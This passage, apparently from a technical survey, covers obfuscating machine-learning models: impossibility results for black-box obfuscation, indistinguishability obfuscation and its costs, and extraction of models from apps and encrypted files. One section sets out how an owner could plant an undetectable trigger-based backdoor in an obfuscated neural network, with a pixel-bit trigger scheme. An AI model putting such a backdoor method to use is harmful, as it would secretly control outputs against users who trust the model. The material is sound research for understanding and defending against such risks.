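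Suppose the owner obfuscates C and D by any method and gives both results to an attacker, who runs the obfuscated D with the obfuscated C as its input. The obfuscated programs compute the same functions as the originals, so the output is 1. If the owner had obfuscated Z in place of C, the output would be 0 unless β were all zeros, which has a probability of 2^−128. The attacker can therefore tell C from Z with near certainty without understanding any of the code.

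Someone with only black-box access to C and D cannot submit C to D, because he does not have the text of C. He can try inputs on C, but each has only one chance in 2^128 of being α. He can also write programs and submit them to D, but a program written without knowledge of β has only one chance in 2^128 of returning β on α. If he makes 2^40 queries, about a trillion, the chance that any of them gives a nonzero answer is at most 2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88, or one in 3 × 10^26. If none does, he sees only zeros, as he would if Z replaced C.

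If O were a VBB obfuscator for pairs of programs, some simulator would output 1 almost always when the pair is C and D, and almost never when it is Z and D. But the simulator has only black-box access to the programs, so it can hardly ever tell the two cases apart. No simulator can therefore match the attacker, which contradicts the definition of VBB obfuscation.

According to Barak and colleagues, all their impossibility proofs rest on one difference between having a program and having black-box access to it. Anyone who has the program, however scrambled, has a short description of the function it computes and can give that description to other programs as input. Black-box access provides no such description.

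A program submitted to D might never finish, so D must stop running it after a fixed number of steps and return 0. The definition limits how much obfuscation can slow a program, so the owner can set this number high enough for the obfuscated C to finish.

### From two programs to one

The attack also works if the owner releases only one program, because C and D can be combined into one. Let F take an extra bit b, with F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). An attacker who receives an obfuscated F makes two copies and fixes b at 0 in one to get a working C and at 1 in the other to get a working D. He then runs D on C as before. Black-box access to F is equivalent to black-box access to both C and D, so the bound of 2^−88 still holds.

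This completes the proof for Turing machines, which model programs that accept inputs of any length. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions and holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time.

### Why circuits need an extra step

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. An image classifier that accepts pictures of one size and always performs the same arithmetic is closer to a circuit than to a Turing machine, so model owners need to know whether the result covers circuits too.

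The attack on F fails for circuits because D cannot accept a circuit description longer than its input. The attacker gets working versions of C and D from the same obfuscated circuit, so they are equally large. If that circuit has a million gates and D accepts 10,000 bits, the description of C is far too long. Giving D a longer input does not help, because F then grows too, and the obfuscator may enlarge it further.

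Barak and colleagues solve this by redesigning D so that the attacker can pass C to it one gate at a time. The new D contains α, β and a secret encryption key, and it answers three kinds of request:

- Asked for bit number i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns an encryption of the result.
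- Given 128 encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns α if they spell out β. Otherwise it returns zeros.

The owner merges this D with C into one circuit and obfuscates it. Suppose the attacker's working C has a million gates. He makes 128 requests to get the encrypted bits of α. Then he uses D to compute the encrypted result of each gate in C, in order, which takes a million requests. He now holds an encryption of C(α), which is β, although he cannot read it. He submits these 128 encrypted bits to D and receives α. He then runs C on α and gets a nonzero output, which Z never produces. Every request is short, however large the obfuscated circuit is.

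A user with black-box access can't see the program's gates, so he can't work through them. He can collect encrypted bits and combine them, but if the encryption scheme is good, he can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. The proof replaces D's answers one by one with encryptions of 0 and shows that anyone who noticed a replacement could break the encryption. Once every answer is an encryption of 0, the answers contain no information about α.

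The attack works only if the attacker can see the circuit's gates. Barak and colleagues also describe a hypothetical device that anyone can use, which gives each circuit a random-looking code number and runs the circuit for anyone who supplies that number. With this device, efficient VBB obfuscation of circuits is possible, because an obfuscated circuit contains only a number and a call to the device. Trusted hardware is an attempt to build something similar.

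### Why the result needs no unproved assumption

The encryption inside D exists only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. The result for circuits therefore seems to depend on an unproved belief.

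Barak and colleagues remove this dependence for efficient obfuscators. If an efficient VBB obfuscator exists, it can use random bits r to obfuscate a circuit that returns a secret bit b on a secret input α and 0 on every other input. The function that maps (α, b, r) to the obfuscated circuit is then a one-way function. It is easy to compute because the obfuscator is efficient, and hard to invert because inverting it would reveal b, which black-box access reveals only to someone who happens to try α.

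The proof that VBB obfuscation is impossible for circuits relies on one-way functions. An efficient VBB obfuscator would imply that such functions exist, so the proof rules out efficient obfuscators without having to assume them. It still needs that assumption to rule out obfuscators with unlimited computing time.

### Programs that reveal their own source code

An attacker can learn far more than one bit. Barak and colleagues add a part to the merged program that returns, on the input α, a full description of D and another secret string γ. An attacker who holds any program for the same function can find α as before, use it to get β, D and γ, and write out the original source code. The attack takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the program the attacker holds. Someone with only black-box access cannot efficiently tell γ from random bits.

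An obfuscator fails on such programs, which are called unobfuscatable, even if it is allowed unlimited time, needs to work on only a small share of them, and needs to hide only one bit that everyone agreed on in advance. Watermarks that leave a program's function exactly unchanged fail too, because the attacker can rebuild the unmarked original.

Programs with a practical purpose can have the same weakness. Starting from any secure signature scheme, Barak and colleagues modify the signing program so that it attaches two extra items to each signature. One is the output of an unobfuscatable program H on the same message. The other is the signing key, combined bit by bit with H's secret γ so that only someone who knows γ can recover it. To people who receive only the signatures, the extra items look like noise, and forging a signature is as hard as before. But anyone who has the signing program,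 however it is obfuscated, can reconstruct H, extract γ and recover the key. Some encryption schemes have the same property, so no method can make every secret-key encryption program safe to publish.

### Approximate copies and outside information

Model owners tolerate small errors, so an obfuscator that is allowed to make some might seem more likely to succeed. Barak and colleagues consider a version in which the obfuscated program may be wrong on any given input with probability at most ε, taken over the obfuscator's random choices. Such an obfuscator could try to predict which requests the attacker will send to D and corrupt exactly those answers.

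Changing D so that the attacker receives freshly randomised encryptions prevents this. Each request then depends on the obfuscated circuit only through two hidden bits and the choice of one of 16 possible gates. That makes 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 cases, so the answer to each request is wrong with probability at most 64ε. If ε is one in a billion, an attack on a million gates succeeds at least 93% of the time.

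A looser rule would require the obfuscated program to agree with the original only on most inputs from some distribution. This is closer to how people judge models, by their accuracy on typical inputs. Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation was possible under this rule. In *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, Bitansky and Paneth proved that it is still impossible in general if trapdoor permutations exist. A trapdoor permutation rearranges all strings of a given length in a way that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can efficiently reverse. In their journal article, Bitansky and Paneth (2015) describe the question as settled.

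The impossibility of a general obfuscator still holds when the obfuscator can use a random oracle, an imaginary hash function that gives a fresh random answer to every new input. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth proved this using a strengthened kind of unobfuscatable function. Their result also covers obfuscated programs that agree with the original on only a significant fraction of inputs.

Attackers may also have auxiliary information, meaning prior knowledge related to the program. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (Ajorian, Lavoie and Tschudin, 2024) summarises work by Goldwasser and Kalai showing that such knowledge makes VBB obfuscation harder and, for many natural classes of functions, impossible. These include functions that cryptographers might actually want to hide, whereas the original proof used programs built to fail. However, Goldwasser and Kalai's result depends on demanding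 a stronger form of security.

Programs C and D show how prior knowledge can help an attacker. A user who receives only a well-hidden C cannot tell it from Z, but he can if he already has a well-hidden D from another product. Users of commercial models often have related information, such as the public base model that the owner fine-tuned, an earlier release, or a technical report on the training. A security proof that assumes an attacker with no prior knowledge doesn't cover these users.

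### Functions that an owner can hide

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for all programs, but some functions can still be obfuscated. One example is a point function, which returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, as a password checker does. Instead of storing the password α, the program can store h(α), where h is a hash function, and accept an input x if h(x) = h(α). If h behaves like a random oracle, an attacker who reads the stored value can only use it to test guesses, which black-box access already allows.

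*On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) credits Lynn and colleagues with obfuscating point functions in the random-oracle setting, and Wee with a method that doesn't need a random oracle. Canetti and Dakdouk extended this to functions that return a longer string instead of a single 1. Program C is a function of this kind, so an owner can hide C by itself, and this protection fails only when the attacker also gets D.

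Compute-and-compare programs are more general than point functions. Such a program contains a function f, a target value y and a message z. On input x, it returns z if f(x) equals y, and nothing otherwise. A point function is the case in which f leaves its input unchanged. In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis, and independently Goyal, Koppula and Waters, showed how to obfuscate these programs if Learning with Errors is hard. Their methods require y to be hard to guess, even for someone who knows f and z.

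The function f can be large enough to contain a neural network, but the condition on y makes these programs poorly suited to selling a model's answers. A compute-and-compare program returns nothing on almost every input that anyone can find, whereas a customer expects a useful answer to every ordinary question. An owner could instead put the decryption key for a model's weights in z and sell the input that makes the program output it. But a customer who used that input once would have the key, and therefore the weights, permanently.

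Other results cover particular cryptographic tasks under modified definitions. Hohenberger and colleagues, for example, obfuscated a program that takes a message encrypted for one person and re-encrypts it for another. Ajorian and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the known classes are the only ones that can be VBB-obfuscated, so it is still unknown what else an owner could hide.

### What the theorem means for neural networks

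A neural network can compute anything a Boolean circuit can. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the ReLU unit max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a AND b", and 1 − a computes "NOT a". These two operations are enough to build any circuit, so a circuit with a million gates becomes a network of about a million units. The rounding and the penalty that Chen and colleagues used for pseudorandom functions would keep a user from learning more by submitting values between 0 and 1. A compiler that gave VBB security to every network would therefore give it to every circuit, which is impossible.

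Restricting the compiler to shallow networks does not avoid the problem. Barak and colleagues show that, if factoring certain large numbers is hard, some threshold circuits cannot be obfuscated even though their depth stays constant as they grow. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs reaches a set value, as the earliest artificial neurons did. A vendor who claims to turn any model into a perfect black box using software alone is therefore claiming something impossible.

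But the theorem does not show that a particular trained network is impossible to hide. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived. It contains machinery for evaluating a circuit on encrypted bits, and there is no reason to expect training on photographs or speech to produce that. Ajorian and colleagues likewise think that practical programs are unlikely to be built to reveal themselves in this way. Methods that protect useful models may still exist, but the known positive results mostly concern functions that return nothing on nearly all inputs, or special cryptographic tasks, and ordinary classifiers and language models fall into neither category.

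Functions that can be learned from queries meet the VBB definition, but this gives them no protection. For the straight line f(x) = ax + b, the queries f(0) and f(1) reveal a and b, so a program that displays both numbers openly already meets the definition.

Being hard to learn does not guarantee that a model can be hidden. The signing-key trick also works for models. One can attach the unobfuscatable program H, with its own input, to a model M with weights W. The new model returns M's answer, H's answer, and a copy of W masked by a long stream of random-looking bits generated from γ. The additions don't help users with black-box access, so M remains as hard for them to copy as before. But anyone who has a working version of the new model, however obfuscated, can recover γ and then W. So a proof that obfuscation protects some model would have to use a property of that model other than how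 hard it is to learn.

### A use that leaks for every program that is hard to learn

VBB obfuscation must hide everything that black-box access would not reveal. Saxena and Wyseur ask instead whether the obfuscated code reveals anything that matters in a given use. They describe a use by a scheme and a game that defines what counts as breaking the scheme. An obfuscated program has the white-box property for that use if giving the program to an attacker raises the attacker's chance of winning the game at most negligibly.

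Their main theorem concerns programs that are not approximately learnable, meaning that no efficient learner with black-box access can predict the program's answer to a random input with more than negligible probability. They prove that every family of such programs has a use that is secure against attackers with black-box access but in which every obfuscation fails. This holds under any definition of obfuscation that requires the obfuscated program to give correct answers.

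The proof uses a game with a judge who has black-box access to the program Q and holds a secret string:

1. The judge draws a random input a.
2. The attacker may submit one program Y to the judge.
3. The judge runs Y on a. If the result equals Q(a), he gives the attacker the secret string. Otherwise he returns 0.
4. The attacker wins if he outputs the secret string.

An attacker with an obfuscated copy of Q submits the copy to the judge and wins almost every time. An attacker with only black-box access would have to write a program that agrees with Q on a random input, which he cannot do if Q is not approximately learnable. The judge does the job of program D but is part of the surroundings, not of the program the owner releases, so the theorem covers every family that is hard to learn, not just a few contrived ones. Saxena and Wyseur acknowledge that the way the program is used is now the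 contrived part.

For a model, though, the judge is more realistic than it seems. In the extraction game of Cheng and colleagues, the adversary also hands over a stand-alone program, and the challenger tests it on a fresh input. A user whose obfuscated model runs without tokens can win by submitting it unchanged. No obfuscation of such a model can prevent this, even if it hides the weights perfectly.

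The theorem's condition excludes many models because approximate learning requires little accuracy. For a classifier with ten equally common labels, a program that always gives the same label is right 10% of the time, so the classifier counts as approximately learnable. Saxena and Wyseur remark that they could strengthen the theorem by counting a family as approximately learnable only if a learner can predict it with overwhelming probability. The theorem would then cover a classifier that nobody can copy nearly perfectly. The holder of the program would still win the judge's game almost every time, while a user with black-box access would fail noticeably often.

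Saxena, Wyseur and Preneel (2008), in *White-Box Cryptography*, state the negative result for encryption and signature schemes, where some forms of security hold against attackers with black-box access but fail against those with white-box access. They also give a positive result for a more limited goal, using a scheme in which one secret key x serves both to encrypt and to decrypt. The released program contains a value y, computed from x, that is enough for encrypting but not for decrypting. A user who studies the program still cannot read other people's messages, provided that the bilinear Diffie–Hellman problem is hard and the scheme's hash function behaves like a random oracle.

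This program does not meet the VBB-style definitions that Saxena and Wyseur consider, but it protects the secrets that matter in its intended use. A model owner could likewise aim for a guarantee against a stated attack instead of every possible leak. Designers of white-box ciphers, which are meant to stay secure on a machine the attacker controls, already do this. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) examines which definitions suit digital rights management and mobile payments, and proposes one for ciphers bound to particular hardware.

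## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it would guarantee for a model

Barak and colleagues ruled out perfect hiding, but in the same paper they proposed a weaker goal that their proof leaves open, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An iO compiler hides which of several equivalent programs the owner started from. Cryptographers now know how to build one if certain hardness assumptions hold.

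### What iO hides

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, require two things of an obfuscator O:

1. For every circuit C, the obfuscated circuit O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size, the same input and output lengths, and the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell O(C₀) from O(C₁) with more than a negligible advantage.

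The attacker may choose C₀ and C₁ himself, so he can know both completely. He receives an obfuscated version of one and has to say which one was obfuscated.

In a ReLU unit, for example, doubling the incoming weight from 2 to 4 and halving the outgoing one from 3 to 1.5 leaves the function unchanged. Anyone who opens an ordinary weight file can see which pair the owner used, but nobody could tell from the obfuscated version, even if the unit were one of millions in a network.

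The guarantee applies only if the two circuits agree on every input. Computers store weights in binary, so doubling and halving them is normally exact. Multiplying the incoming weight by 3 and dividing the outgoing one by 3 can change the last digit of some answers through rounding, and the guarantee no longer applies if this happens for even one input.

Two models trained separately on the same data will almost certainly give different outputs for some input, so iO guarantees nothing about how their obfuscated versions compare. The same is true of a model and its quantised version, or a base model and a fine-tuned one.

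An owner with unlimited time could achieve iO without any unproved assumption by going through all circuits in a fixed order and releasing the first one that computes the right function. Equivalent circuits would then produce exactly the same released program. But that program might openly display a secret, and it would still satisfy the definition as long as the secret was the same whichever equivalent circuit the owner started with.

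### The best that any obfuscator can do

Goldwasser and Rothblum gave iO a more useful interpretation in 2007. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) summarises their result as showing that iO is equivalent to best-possible obfuscation when the obfuscator is efficient. Best-possible obfuscation means that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function.

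The argument from iO to best-possible obfuscation compares the owner's program, P, with Q, the program that reveals the least while computing the same function. The owner doesn't need to know Q, but he has to pad P with gates that do nothing until P is as large as Q.

1. P and Q now have the same size and function, so O(P) looks like O(Q).
2. Anyone who has Q can run the obfuscator on it, so O(Q) reveals nothing that Q did not already reveal.
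3. O(P) therefore reveals nothing that Q would not have revealed.

However, if every program for a function leaks a secret, then Q leaks it too, and so does O(P). This is true of the unobfuscatable programs that Barak and colleagues constructed. It is also true of the small ReLU networks whose weights Carlini and colleagues recovered, up to reordering and rescaling, using only the networks' answers, because every program for such a network gives the same answers. If a model runs without tokens, anyone with a working version of it can win the extraction game. In all these cases, iO would still give the best possible protection, but it would not protect what the owner cares about.

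### A signed token inside the obfuscated program

Theorem 2 of Cheng and colleagues says that if iO exists for the relevant models and the owner's signatures are unforgeable, there is a scheme that resists both extraction and forgery. Their scheme starts from almost the same program as the signature lock:

```
answer(x, p):
    if Verify(owner_key, h(x), p) is true:
        return M(x)
    return Noise(x)
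```

Noise is any quick calculation that gives useless answers. The owner obfuscates this program, publishes the result with the public key, and keeps the signing key. A user who opens the file can no longer simply find the test and delete it.

The forgery half of the proof turns a successful token forger A into a signature forger B. B receives the owner's public key and may request signatures on digests of its choice. It has the model, so it can write the program above, obfuscate it and give it to A, forwarding A's token requests. A then produces a token p* for a fresh input x*, and the program's answer is close to M(x*). Obfuscation does not change what the program computes, so the test must have accepted p*. B now has a valid signature on h(x*), a digest nobody had signed, which contradicts the assumption that signatures are unforgeable.

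This half is sound if Noise stays far from the model's real answers and fresh inputs do not share digests with old ones. The proof allows Noise to be a fixed output, but if the model detects a rare disease, a Noise that always returned "healthy" would match it on most scans without any token. An error message would avoid this. The argument relies only on obfuscation preserving the function, not on the secrecy that iO provides, so the unobfuscated lock resists forgery as well.

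For extraction, Cheng and colleagues compare the program above, C₀, with an equivalent program C₁ that mixes the token check thoroughly into the model's arithmetic. iO makes the two obfuscated programs indistinguishable, so a method that removed the check from O(C₀) would also work on O(C₁). They say this is a contradiction because the check in C₁ is inseparable from the model.

But the definition of iO allows the extraction method to work on both obfuscated programs. If an attack extracts the model from O(C₀) 90% of the time, it must succeed about 90% of the time on O(C₁). This is a contradiction only if someone has shown that O(C₁) resists the attack, and reorganising the code does not show that. The proof needs an equivalent program that already hides the model, and iO does not provide one. It only ensures that if such a program exists, and the owner has padded C₀ to at least its size,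 the obfuscated C₀ hides the model equally well.

### A repair for inputs fixed in advance

An owner can get such a program for a restricted kind of user. This repair is an original sketch, not a published theorem. It needs a signature scheme in which the owner can generate either a normal public key or a restricted one, under which N chosen inputs have valid tokens and no string passes the check for any other input. A user who sees the key and the N tokens must be unable to tell which kind of key it is.

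Suppose that someone fixes the N inputs before the owner releases the program, and that the user receives tokens for those inputs only. Now compare three situations:

1. The user gets the obfuscated program of Theorem 2, with the normal key inside, and his N tokens.
2. The owner replaces the normal key with the restricted one. If this noticeably changed the user's chance of extracting the model, the user's attack would be a way to tell the keys apart, which the signature scheme rules out.
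3. The owner obfuscates a different program that does not contain the model. It has a table of the N inputs and their answers. It returns an answer if the input is in the table and the token is valid, and noise in every other case. The program with the restricted key behaves identically, because no valid token exists for any other input. If both programs have the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

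The table program gives the user only N answers from the model. A challenger can efficiently test whether a surrogate works, so the user's success rate can differ only negligibly between the three situations. Breaking the real program is therefore hardly easier than training a surrogate on N answers.

Signatures close to what the repair needs already exist. Koppula, Lewko and Waters introduced splittable signatures in 2015 as a tool for obfuscating Turing machines. One of their special keys accepts only one chosen message and looks normal to someone who has the signature on that message. These properties meet the repair's requirement for N = 1. Their all-but-one key accepts every message except one, so it would leave the model running on practically all inputs and doesn't give the repair by itself.

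For larger N, the owner can include in the public key a commitment to a rule about which inputs are allowed. A commitment is a string that fixes a value without revealing it. A token for x is a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule allows x, which reveals nothing else about the rule. The normal key commits to a rule allowing every input, and the restricted key commits to a rule allowing only the N inputs on the list, with both commitments padded to the same length. If false statements have no valid proofs, no valid token exists under the restricted key for any input off the list.

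The repair has several conditions:

- Different inputs must have different digests. A normal hash function shortens its input, so some unlisted input shares a digest with a listed one and could use its token. The model would answer that input, but the table would return noise. iO does not cover programs that differ even on an input nobody could find. A digest as long as the input can avoid the problem.
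- The noise must not depend on the model, because the table program has to produce the same noise without it.
- The released program must be at least as large as the table of every answer the owner will ever sell for it, counting all customers who might share what they learn. For 784-byte images and 4-byte answers, a million answers take up 788 MB. The weights of the 100,480-parameter network that Carlini and colleagues copied fit in 0.4 MB.
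- The inputs must not depend on the released program. A hospital that scans whoever comes through the door satisfies this, even if it later attacks the code with every tool available. A user who studies the code and then decides what to ask does not.

No proof can drop the last condition for every model. Suppose a model contains the machinery from the circuit version of the impossibility proof, which evaluates gates on encrypted bits, and also reveals the digest of its secret input α. A user could use the digest to buy a token for α without knowing α. He could then buy a token for each gate of the program he had received, work through that program on the encrypted α, and obtain an output that unlocks the model's weights. A user with black-box access would not know which gates to ask for. The inputs that need tokens depend on the released code, so nobody could have listed them beforehand.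 It is an open question whether anything similar could happen with an ordinary trained model.

### Building iO

Nobody had an efficient candidate for iO for twelve years, until Garg and colleagues published one in 2013. Li and Di (2022) explain the candidate's two stages in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security*.

The first stage obfuscates shallow circuits. The obfuscator rewrites the circuit as a long row of matrix pairs. Each input bit selects one matrix from every pair assigned to it, and the product of the selected matrices determines the output. The obfuscator then scrambles the matrices with random factors that cancel in the product. It encodes the scrambled matrices with a multilinear map, which lets the user multiply encoded numbers and check whether the result is zero, but not read the numbers.

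The second stage uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to extend this to all circuits. The user runs the encrypted program on his input and gets an encrypted answer. A small obfuscated circuit checks that he did the calculation correctly and decrypts only the answer. For a neural network, the weights would stay encrypted throughout, and the obfuscation would protect the small circuit that contains the decryption key.

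Li and Di concede that the assumption about multilinear maps is not very sound, and cryptanalysts did break it. Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced it with four assumptions that researchers had studied for other purposes:

- Learning with Errors is hard.
- A related problem is hard in which only a small share of the equations contain errors. It is a version of Learning Parity with Noise.
- A standard problem about pairings, a kind of multiplication for points on elliptic curves, is hard.
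- There is a pseudorandom generator that produces substantially more bits than it receives, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random.

In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai published a version that does not need Learning with Errors. These constructions are the most credible evidence that iO exists, but a large quantum computer would break their assumption about pairings. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, therefore describe the Jain–Lin–Sahai construction as not secure against quantum attacks.

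Researchers have tried to get around this with lattice problems, the family that includes Learning with Errors. One approach starts with a weaker obfuscator, whose output may be nearly as large as a table of all the original program's outputs, provided it is somewhat smaller. Cini and colleagues cite a proof that such an obfuscator, combined with Learning with Errors, would give full iO. Even the weaker obfuscator has been difficult to build. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say that every current lattice candidate relies on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them known to be broken. To narrow the problem, they ask whether an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would be enough to build one for all programs if Learning with Errors is hard.

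iO is also awkward to test directly, because an attacker defeats it only with two circuits that agree on every input, and nobody can check this agreement by trying all the inputs of a large circuit. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) study a version that covers only programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular logical system, and they base it on a form of iO whose failure researchers could verify efficiently. For the ReLU unit with doubled and halved weights, the proof of equivalence takes one line of algebra. Checking that two large networks agree would be far harder if they had no such relation between them.

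### How Diamond iO works and what weakens it

Most recent constructions build iO from functional encryption, in which a key for a function f turns an encryption of x into f(x) and reveals nothing more about x. For each bit of input to the obfuscated program, the user must run the encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) identifies this nesting as a major source of inefficiency and replaces it with matrix multiplication.

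In this construction, the obfuscated program contains two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The user starts with a published vector and multiplies it by the matching matrix for each bit in turn. For a 64-bit input, 128 matrices are enough to reach 2^64 different results. Each multiplication also changes the secret key hidden in the result. If all inputs shared a key, the user could recover it by subtracting the encoding of one input from that of another.

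Security depends on Learning with Errors (LWE) and two less familiar assumptions, evasive LWE and the new all-product LWE. The proof for general circuits also uses an idealised model of a pseudorandom function. In the June slides for *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) acknowledges recent attacks on evasive LWE as an earlier scheme had used it. He says that rounding some values or choosing the pseudorandom function honestly prevents these attacks. He may be right, but an assumption that needed such an adjustment so recently is a poor basis for protecting a model worth millions of dollars.

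### The largest programs anyone has obfuscated

In theory, obfuscation doesn't have to make programs much larger. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites constructions in which the obfuscated circuit is twice the size of the original, plus a term that depends on the security parameter, the circuit's depth and the length of its input. It concludes that the overhead should be tolerable for its intended use. But the formula only describes how the size grows, and the additional term can be enormous even for tiny programs.

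*Idea* (2015) tested Garg and colleagues' candidate and found it far from practical. In a 2017 experiment, researchers obfuscated a program that returns 1 only if all 32 of its input bits are 1. This took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6 GB file, which ran in 77 milliseconds. They estimated that an obfuscated version of the encryption standard AES would take up 18 petabytes and need about 272 years for a single run.

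Machina iO, the team behind Diamond iO, is part of the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a Zero Knowledge podcast newsletter about an interview with the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A table of every output for a 4-bit input has 16 rows and takes up two bytes if each output is one bit. The table is also a perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, because equivalent circuits have identical tables.

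The team's code was also not yet a complete version of the scheme in June 2025. According to Suegami, the program encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, the homomorphic part supported only linear operations, and the team had found that the pseudorandom function they first chose couldn't be proven secure. The security parameters might also have been too optimistic.

The June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* still calls iO far from practical. It estimates that the new method speeds up the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2^118-fold, so that this step takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time. At that percentage, even if this step took only a nanosecond, the full run would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about 30 million billion years.

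One layer of even a small network is far larger than any of these programs. The first layer of the digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters multiplies 784 pixel values by the weights of 128 units, which takes 100,352 multiplications. With 8-bit numbers, each multiplication and the addition that follows it need roughly 400 logic gates, so the layer has about 40 million gates and 6,272 input bits. The 32-bit program from 2017 needs 31 gates, and AES has around 30,000, less than a thousandth of the layer's total. Multiplying by a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a common size in a language model with 7 billion parameters, would need almost 7 billion gates.

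According to PSE's *Machina iO* page, the team aims to obfuscate and run a program with at least 64 input bits, enough for eight greyscale pixels, in the third quarter of 2026. The team describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale" and lists the roadmap as 10% complete.

### Backdoors in an obfuscated model

If iO became practical, it would also expose the user to the risk of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer when the input contains a secret trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2024 how to combine iO with other cryptographic tools to plant a backdoor in an obfuscated neural network. Nobody can detect this backdoor efficiently, even with full access to the released weights and architecture.

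In the basic scheme for a model that reads images, the owner adds a rule to the program. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and let r be the lowest bit of each of 128 chosen pixels. If G(r) equals a stored string s, the program returns the answer the owner wants. Otherwise it runs the model. Changing the bits in r changes each pixel's brightness by at most one level out of 256, which nobody would notice.

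1. A dishonest owner picks a secret r* and stores s = G(r*). He can now control the answer for any image by writing r* into its lowest bits, or sell r* to someone else.
2. Suppose that s were a random 256-bit string instead. G has at most 2^128 possible outputs, so the chance that any r triggers the rule is at most 2^−128. Without the secret r*, nobody can efficiently distinguish this s from the dishonest owner's.
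3. Apart from that tiny chance, the program with a random s computes exactly the same function as the honest model. If the owner pads the honest model to the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

A user therefore has no efficient way to tell the obfuscated backdoored model from one without a backdoor, even by reading the code, changing it or running it on millions of images. A bank that bought such a model to assess scanned loan applications could not discover by examining it that some applicants knew how to get approved.

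The user can block this trigger by replacing the lowest bits of every image with random ones before requesting a token. But an owner could hide a trigger in parts of the input that affect ordinary answers, and randomizing those parts would make the model less accurate. Unlike the provider of a remote service, the owner of an obfuscated local model can't swap it without the user noticing, but the user still has to trust whatever the owner put into it. An owner could address this by letting an independent auditor inspect the original model and supplying a zero-knowledge proof that the released program is an obfuscation of the model the auditor inspected.

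## Software obfuscation in use and how it is undone

Nobody can yet ship a useful model under indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), so owners use methods that have no security proof. They encrypt the model file, disguise its contents, or compile the model into machine code that is hard to follow. Such disguises are heuristic obfuscation, which relies on reverse engineering being difficult. The only evidence for its strength is how long it has resisted attack and who the attackers were.

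### Models inside phone apps

Phone apps are the largest public collection of models running on users' machines. In 2021, Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did nothing to protect their models. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the protected apps by simple methods of watching the apps run.

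According to Huang and colleagues, attackers today unpack the app and look for files with a typical model-file extension, such as .tflite, or for words that a particular AI library leaves behind. If the app encrypts its model, they let it decrypt the file and copy the result from memory. The tool DeMistify automates this for large numbers of apps. More recently, the marking tool THEMIS, which has to rebuild an app's model in writable form before it can change anything, succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google's store, or 81%. The failures came from apps that resisted repackaging or decrypted their models in an unfamiliar way. Huang and colleagues therefore caution that theft is far from trivial when a developer has written custom encryption or a custom AI library.

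### Encrypted weight files

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a popular file format for language models. The header of a Safetensors file lists the name, shape and position of every weight matrix, and the body contains their values. CryptoTensors encrypts each matrix with its own random key and encrypts those keys with a master key. The customer's software gets the master key from a local file or a server called a key broker. The header stays readable, so existing software can still load one matrix at a time, but anyone can also read the model's architecture from it. A digital signature shows whether someone has altered the header.

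Zhu and colleagues measured how much encryption increased file size and loading time for six models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. For the largest, it added 178 KB to the file. Loading time rose from 21 to 108 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running models, and from 8 to 112 seconds in another, vLLM. Most of the extra time probably comes from a simple implementation, since decryption took only 14% of the loading time for a 300 MB matrix and copying took much of the rest.

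Once loaded, the models generated text about as fast as before, because the software decrypts each matrix once and keeps the readable version in memory. A licensed customer can copy it from there, so the format protects only against outsiders, such as someone who steals a disk or downloads the file from a public site. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but not the keys, and they report no attacks on the format.

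The file can also carry rules, such as which machines may run the model. The loading software checks some of them on the customer's machine, where the customer can delete these checks as easily as the one in the signature lock. The key broker checks others on its own server and can withhold the key, but it cannot take the key back from a customer who already has it.

### Disguised model files

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, disguise models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format, now called LiteRT. Their tool rewrites both the model file and the library that runs it, in five ways:

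1. Renaming gives every layer a meaningless name. A convolution layer might become "Tozwyu", and two layers of the same type no longer share a name.
2. Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code.
3. Neural structure obfuscation replaces the true size of each layer's output with a false one.
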